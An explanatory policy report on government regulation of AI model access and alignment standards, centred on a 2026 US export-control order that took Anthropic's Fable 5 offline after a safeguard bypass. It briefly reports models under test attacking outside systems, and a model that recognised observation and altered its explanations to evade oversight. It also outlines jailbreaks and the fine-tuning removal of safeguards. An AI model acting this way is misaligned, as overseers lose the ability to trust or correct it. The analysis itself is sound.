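# Can governments regulate access to AI models or define alignment standards?

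## What regulating access and defining alignment mean

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to write, reason, program and operate software on request. What it has learned is stored as numbers called weights, a trillion or more in the largest models, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Models at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models. The same model can help a hospital find a flaw in its software or help a thief exploit it, so governments have tried to control who can use such models and how the models behave. The second concern is usually called alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the aims and keeps to the limits that people have set for it. People disagree about who should set those aims and limits.

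The Global Network Initiative's survey *Government Interventions in AI* finds that duties to manage risk are the most common form of government intervention. It also records rules on training data, controls on what models may output, liability for harm, export controls and, in China, a licence before deployment. Any such requirement has to apply to someone who can carry it out, and who that is depends on how users reach the model.

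### Forms of access

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides an access decision into three components: which part of the model to share (its outputs, weights or training data), what the recipient may do with that part, and who the recipient is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that only the developer can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. For a government, the important difference between these levels is how much access the provider can still withdraw.

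Under hosted access, the model stays on machines that the provider controls. People use it through a website or an app, or programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers travel back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring usage, limiting its rate, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model among the things a developer can do under this arrangement. A government can therefore restrict access with a single order to the developer. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) that in June 2026 the US government told the American developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two models, and the company shut them off for everyone. A government could also give the order to another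 company in the chain. In testimony to the US Congress, Chilson (2025) gave the example of a smartphone app that calls an OpenAI model through an API, on Microsoft's cloud service, which runs on Nvidia hardware. A government could cut off that app's users by instructing either the app's maker or Microsoft.

A provider cannot take back the answers its model has already given, and a competitor who collects enough of them can use them to train its own model. This is called distillation. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the API's owner is in the best position to catch it, because the owner can see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before any regulator can.

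A developer can also restrict hosted access to selected partners. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving computer-security defenders a head start over attackers, describes three options for early access: open it to all security developers, grant it to those who can meet a specific need of defenders, or deny it by default and admit only those who serve the highest-priority sectors. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept out of general release and offered to a small group of firms, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. A provider can close a partner's account as quickly as anyone else's, but the partner keeps whatever it has already found, such as a list of unpatched software flaws. A government order on this kind of access would cover who may have it, how they prove who they are, and how long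 they have the model before the public does. The government may also want early access itself, an option the White House was weighing in May 2026, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell this as a service, in which the customer uploads the examples and the provider adjusts a copy of the model's weights and hosts the result. The provider can delete the copy because it never leaves the provider's machines. But the provider ran its pre-release safety tests on the original weights, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards. A government could order the provider to inspect the uploaded examples, verify the customer, or repeat the tests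 on each altered copy, which is more work than testing one model once.

Publishing a model's weights ends the provider's control over every downloaded copy. The benefits are large, because users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a language that no big company serves, and study its inner workings. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists broader access, customisation and local use among the distinctive properties of downloadable models, along with two that trouble regulators: nobody can rescind access, and nobody can monitor or moderate use. A developer can therefore delay release but not reverse it. Built-in safeguards offer weak protection, since training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, and Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for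 people with no skill. They add that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so the danger from those models comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

The simplest time for a government to issue an order is therefore before a model is published, when the order can be directed at the developer. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, would let a government block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. A staged release is a milder option. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, before wider access and an API followed, and the weights were released last. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice, though Z.AI, which developed the model, co-authored their framework.

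After publication a government has to work through intermediaries and users:

- Model repositories, the websites from which people download weights, can remove a model. Hugging Face, the best known, launched its hosting service without any public terms of service, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) traces its fuller rules to a controversy over one model, GPT-4chan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal stops many casual users and does not stop a motivated one, who can find a copy elsewhere.
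- Cloud companies rent out the hardware that large models need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for legal duties on them to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against violations.
- Users and suppliers can face criminal penalties. A provision of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying such a tool, whoever trained the underlying model. The official text still marks the provision as prospective.

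MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, relies on the first two of these channels when he argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model could have a real effect because it would reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He concedes that the ban would not easily reach facilities, companies and customers abroad.

### Alignment in a single request

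Suppose a landlord in Madrid asks a chat assistant whether a prospective tenant has ever failed to pay his debts. A newspaper reported twelve years ago that he had. The tenant has since invoked the European "right to be forgotten", and a court has ruled that services answering questions about him must leave out the report. What does an aligned assistant reply?

The assistant can give only one answer, but the landlord's wishes, the developer's intent, the law and honesty each call for a different one. The landlord wants everything, including the old report. In this example, the developer has told its model to stay out of background checks on private individuals, so following the developer's intent means declining. The law requires the assistant to omit the report but lets it share anything else it finds. Honesty, which most people say they want from these systems, counts against an answer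 that omits the one relevant fact but seems complete.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, discuss this conflict between honesty and European law. They propose omitting as little as the law allows and disclosing that a legal requirement has affected the answer. Where the law forbids even that disclosure, they propose publishing a general description of the restrictions in force. They would tolerate legally required silence but treat legally required false statements differently. The proposal is sensible, but it does not quite work in Madrid, because a landlord who reads that the law has removed something from an answer about debts can guess what it was.

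The example involves two problems, both called "alignment". Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, distinguish the normative problem of specifying how a system should act from the technical problem of making it comply. Developers now typically write the specifications themselves, in documents such as a "constitution" or "model spec", and Kolt and colleagues find that the choices behind these documents are often opaque and lack public input. They propose that AI systems follow the law as a minimum, because legislatures and courts have a legitimacy that companies lack. Someone must then decide which law applies. If the landlord were in Texas, the tenant in Spain and the developer in California, the laws of three jurisdictions could apply, and the location of the servers may add a fourth. Kolt and colleagues leave open which jurisdiction's law should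 apply in such cases and who is authorised to decide.

Even with a perfect specification, there is still the technical problem of getting a model to follow it. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call this problem unsolved and say it led to a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models under test attacked outside computer systems. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and disagreement about values had little to do with it.

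### A property, a test result or a process

A legislator who has settled on an aim still has to choose what to require. The law could require a property of the model. In the tenant's case, this could be that the assistant never reveals information that a court has ordered services to omit. Such a rule is attractive because it covers every possible question, including those nobody has thought of, but for the same reason no one can verify that a model meets it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers cannot yet scale mathematical proofs of safety to large models, and people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The provider would break the law at the first leak unless the regulator tolerated some leaks and said how many.

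Specifying how many failures are allowed turns the requirement into a test result. For example, the assistant may leak at most once on a thousand set questions about such persons. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test, but it is hard to infer from the result how the model will behave elsewhere. OpenAI reported that on one of its internal benchmarks for computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in a misaligned way 18.8% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so only 3.4% of the time. Yet Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and altered its explanations accordingly. Astra would have passed a legal limit of 5% on the computer-use benchmark and its predecessor would have failed, but a regulator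 would still have known little about how Astra behaved when it detected no observer.

A law can also prescribe a process for the company and set no requirements for the model itself. For example, it could require the provider to keep a register of court orders, test every new version against it, log complaints and report leaks within ten days. An inspector can check all this from documents and interviews. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) prefers rules that apply to large developers over rules that apply to particular models or uses. MacCarthy and Beier add as a reason that the harm in the events of 2026 occurred during development and testing, so an examination at release would have come too late. However, a company can follow every step and still release a model that leaks. It therefore matters who sets the level of acceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers'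 own safety frameworks typically contained no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and that standardised external audits did not exist. A law that only requires a company to follow its own framework lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Measuring a model by its training

Whatever a law requires, it must also specify which models it covers. Legislators cannot measure danger directly, and many have settled for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. A standard approximation is

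operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the weights and a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from about two operations per weight to run a token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the weight should change. Take an imaginary model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

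That is more than three times 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a little over a third of 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law on frontier developers. With the same text, a model would cross the lower line at about 110 billion parameters and the higher one at about 1.1 trillion. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part enters the sum.)

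The measure is practical because a developer can calculate it before training begins and an outsider can check it. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud companies largely already have the information that shows whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the work has used. But the measure counts only arithmetic operations, so better training data or distillation from a stronger model can make a system much more capable while barely changing the total.

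### Three obstacles

Critics who think such rules must fail usually cite the structure of the AI market, the worldwide availability of comparable models, or the difficulty of definition.

AI companies have most of the computing power and expertise that a government would need to regulate them. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, Hatheway reports, and most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier system work for the firms that build one. A regulator must therefore learn from these firms what is dangerous and how to test for it. The firms have a commercial interest in the answer, because costly rules burden smaller rivals more and limits on open models remove their cheapest competition. Restricting access increases this dependence. An open letter on Microsoft's website (2026) warns that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points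 of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers.

A national rule also binds only those within the nation's reach, and model weights can be copied abroad in minutes at almost no cost. There is no shipment to intercept and, as Stout remarks, no revenue to embargo. Even putting a foreign developer on the US trade blacklist does not prevent an American from downloading its published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so whatever one government withholds will soon be available elsewhere. The journalist Tony Peng concludes that a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the weights, though MacCarthy, who quotes him, disagrees.

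On this view, nobody can define what a rule should require or which models it should cover. People disagree about whose aims a model should serve, no test establishes that it serves them, and compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval for the broad release of a top model. He said the answer to every request would be no until somebody wrote a standard. An undefined standard also leaves officials free to punish whom they like. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

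## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The approvals that Ball complained about began with the order on foreign nationals, which the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic as a letter on Friday 12 June 2026. The order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Washington had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. Anthropic complied within hours, but the government found it harder to decide what the company must do to get the models back.

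### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic had first restricted access on its own, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and participants in the programme, Project Glasswing, reported finding and fixing numerous flaws with it, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. By early June, Anthropic was expanding the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200. It also removed users when officials worried about them. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic revoked access in a case involving a global telecom company without being threatened with export controls.

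On 2 June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and computer security (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of new models. The agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability and set a threshold on them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation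 factions.

The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no limit on how long they may have a model to themselves. The 30 days run before the release to partners, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that nothing requires a public release after that. A model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and does not restrict whatever authority the Commerce Department already has under other laws. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

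NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that measures when a model has become dangerous. Stout, who approved of the voluntary approach, warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could turn into gatekeeping that favours established firms.

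### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the signing and well before the agencies had designed anything. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

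Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using their technique, they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the White House, and a day of tense phone calls followed.

The two sides describe those calls differently. In an account Fortune (2026) published two days later, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic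 does seem to have disputed that the issue was serious, arguing that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things.

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that some officials also accused Anthropic of ignoring the new executive order by releasing Fable 5 without explicit approval. The order's text makes this a weak complaint, because it required no approval and the voluntary procedure did not yet exist. But there may have been an informal understanding. An official said Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

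The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. From that moment Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any location outside the United States or to any foreign person inside the country, including its own foreign employees.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the restriction, and each implies a different point at which it should end. If the danger was the bypass, a repaired safeguard would remove it. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. In that case the end date depended on how fast federal agencies could patch software, whatever Anthropic did. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military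 intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated concern in the letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* added that China might try to copy Mythos through distillation. Anthropic would have to know who its customers were to guard against that.

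There is a good case for acting at once. Only the safeguards separated the public from a model that Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learn on a Friday of a hole in those safeguards cannot know by evening how large it is. If it is large, they cannot undo the attacks that follow while they wait, whereas acting on a small hole deprives customers of a product for some weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, also denied that the department had simply taken a company's word. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026), and he said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

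But losing the product also had a security downside, because defenders were using it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the order, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web.

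### Why a ban on foreign nationals reached everyone

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A provider subject to such a rule must therefore know each user's nationality as well as their location.

Hosted services do not usually record their users' citizenship. A provider can guess a user's location from an email address, payment method and internet address, but it cannot reliably tell a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. Business accounts are harder to check, because one account may serve a thousand employees or pass on requests from the users of another company's app. Limiting access to American companies would not have been enough either, because their employees may be foreign. Some developers at Legion LegalTech, a San Jose firm that makes software for lawyers,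 are Canadians who work from Canada.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The department also threatened criminal charges in its letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A company in that position will cut off every user rather than risk a violation each time it misjudges someone's nationality.

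Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would block Fable 5 at home, wanted that result, and used export control because it was the tool available. The official's remark about keeping the model locked down is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. If Transformer is right, the department used export law to block domestic access indirectly, since that law gives it no general power over sales between Americans.

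Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply because it now had a list of named organisations and no longer had to establish anyone's nationality. Fable 5, whose users were anonymous members of the public, stayed offline.

### How the models came back

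Lutnick wrote in the second letter that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported the next day that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, which other agencies had already judged safe.

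Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often than the old one during ordinary programming.

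Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Cyber Security News (2026), in his letter he based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Publicly, Lutnick said that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). This use of the word is unusual because it implies that a model must serve the government's aims, whereas the changes Anthropic made were a better filter for one technique and promises about its own conduct.

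### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something that doesn't require one under the general rules. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

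Both grounds require an item that the regulations cover and an act that counts as exporting it. The lawyers see problems with both requirements. The department had never before treated a model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item, and the letter did not identify what item Fable 5 was necessary for.

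It is harder to show that an export took place. If one of Legion's developers in Canada sends Fable 5 a page of code and gets back a list of errors, neither the model's weights nor its source code has moved. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely in this way is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on the department's website when it sent the letter. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

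The government's best answer is that the regulations exist to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile militaries, and that users of a hosted model get those capabilities without needing the weights. This is a persuasive policy argument, but it does not show that Congress has already given the department the authority. It also does not explain why the order applies worldwide, even to a British government laboratory, which is not an obvious route to Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the military intelligence concern has a factual basis in the public record, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

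Some members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that the action had gone through no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that licence applications do. His answer is consistent with the regulation, but it leaves open whether the statute, which the is-informed letter also relied on, required more.

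A court may never decide whether the order was lawful. Legion sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and should be set aside. Anthropic did not join the case. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. American courts sometimes reject that argument when the defendant is free to repeat the conduct, and the department expressly kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments or circumstances change.

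### What standard Fable 5 had failed

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases of frontier models. Whether that is true depends on what the standard was, and the department had not published one.

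A rule against any known jailbreak would indeed be impossible to meet. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and says that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses. The improved classifier illustrates the problem. Suppose it misses one attempt in a hundred and each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who tries a hundred times then gets through at least once with a probability of

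1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In practice the provider would probably notice the attempts and close the account, and Anthropic says that any answers the safeguard fails to block lack the detail an attacker needs. Even so, the government accepted a safeguard that sometimes fails, so by the end of June it cannot have been requiring zero failures.

A more lenient rule would forbid only universal jailbreaks, which open up a wide range of harmful behaviour. Fable 5 would have passed on both 12 June and 30 June, since no tester had found one. Passing would not have shown that none existed, however, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

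The third possibility is to ask what the jailbreak gives an attacker that he could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran this comparison. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, attackers could still get from older models anything the shutdown denied them. However, these were Anthropic's own tests, and its first account of the incident was milder than its later one. On 12 June it described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the code showing how to exploit one of them until its account of 30 June.

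Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, centred on this comparison. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others can find it. The total score determines which of five levels it gets, from informational to critical. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level regardless of the other factors. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique seems to belong at that level.

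Of these three rules, the comparison makes the most sense because it measures what a recall would prevent. Its drawback is that the result changes as other tools improve, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would rank as serious, but the same behaviour would score nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. The standard therefore loosens whenever a developer anywhere releases a more capable model with weaker safeguards, and an American regulator who adopted it would let foreign laboratories set part of the American limit. The comparison also takes time. Anthropic was already making the argument by telephone on 12 June, but officials could not check it before the evening.

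### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at the government's request, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Steptoe reports that the flagship version went to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, that the list is not public and that there is no way to apply to join it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

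This time officials made a request, two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best product offline. They sent no public order and did not have to define what counts as an export. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that one of them had already said any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

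The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders can therefore learn how the review works for models that came after GPT-5.6 only from the outline in the executive order and whatever companies and officials choose to disclose.

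The secrecy matters most for the choice of trusted partners. A rural hospital or a small security firm may have a strong claim to early access, but it cannot show that it meets criteria it has never seen. Just Security notes that within a day of the executive order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for designation. The advice is sound, but it suggests that access will go to organizations that can afford to pursue it. Adam Conner, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, imagines a president who names his own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. Conner offers no evidence that this has happened, but he argues that nobody would find out if the rules were secret.

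### Acting fast and publishing criteria

When the order was signed, Ball argued that its voluntary programme would in practice be an involuntary system of preapproval, and by late June he thought he had been proved right. He now works for OpenAI, so he has an interest in the matter. Conner, who is on the other side of American politics, reaches the same conclusion. He thinks the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the executive now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

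"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, but a licensing law would normally also specify what an applicant must submit, when to expect an answer and where to appeal. OpenAI had to wait for permission without any of these assurances.

Few of the critics deny that the state should be able to stop a release. Anthropic says the government should have this power under a transparent statutory process. Transformer says licensing may be necessary, but objects that officials acted after the launch and without any agreed threshold. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Several bills propose something similar.

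Urgency explains much of what happened on 12 June. The government had a report of a bypass in a product that was already public, did not know how serious it was, and could not have completed an ordinary rulemaking in time. A private letter to one company was fast, and a better-designed emergency power would probably also let officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. But urgency explains less of what came later. By 26 June the department had spent two weeks studying Fable 5. OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 before launch, so they were not rushing to contain a model the public already had. Urgency also cannot explain why a framework that officials completed in August was still secret in October.

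Kessler's defence, that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, has some merit. A published threshold goes out of date quickly in this field, and a developer who knows the exact test can train a model to score just below the limit. De Mooy (2026) offers a practical reply in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and points out that export rules have for decades included published, unclassified thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The NSA could keep its test questions classified and still announce which capabilities trigger a review, how long the review lasts and what a developer can do about an adverse result. This would not have delayed the letter of 12 June, but Anthropic would have known on 9 June what it was risking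 by launching, and the officials who took Fable 5 offline would have had a test for deciding when to let it return.

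## Export controls on code and model weights

De Mooy's example of a published threshold, the length of an encryption key, comes from the 1990s, when the US required companies to get a licence to send strong encryption software abroad. The US government tried a similar control on the weights of advanced AI models in January 2025, and China proposed one in October 2026. In all three cases, officials had to decide what counts as an export when a copy can leave over a network, and what to do about material that its owner wants to publish.

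### How encryption code left the country

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence for it. President Clinton moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but the licence requirement stayed. In practice, what separated weak from strong was the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try, so there was an enormous difference between the 40-bit keys that companies could easily export and the 128-bit keys they sold at home:

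2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² keys

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys

Even in 1995, a trillion keys were few enough to search. That August, the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days.

The controls bound large companies, which for years shipped products with weaker encryption abroad. They had much less effect on people who gave code away. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon turned up overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. Officials were also unwilling to restrict printed books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook containing encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code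 as a book the following year. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

By the end of the 1990s the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption to work across borders. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let American firms export most retail encryption products after a one-time technical review, and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government by email.

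This history, which critics of AI controls often cite, supports only part of their case. Encryption rested on published mathematics, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent of PGP without seeing the American code. Nobody can write a model's weights from a description of the model, so a rival has to train its own, which takes a great deal of computing power, or obtain a copy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would also fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers to the page, which is too many to print as a book and scan. The experience of the 1990s shows that a licence requirement is nearly useless once code is public, but it is much weaker evidence about weights that a company has kept on its own machines.

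### What *Bernstein* and *Junger* decided

Two lawsuits from this period are usually cited for the claim that code is speech. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. He argued that the licence requirement kept him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). He called this a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

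A federal district court agreed in 1996. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals panel also ruled for him, two to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and left applicants without meaningful review in court.

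The panel limited its ruling to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It expressed no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Mark and Scher say the court denied protection to object code, which goes further than the opinion did. This matters because their argument about model weights depends on comparing weights with object code.

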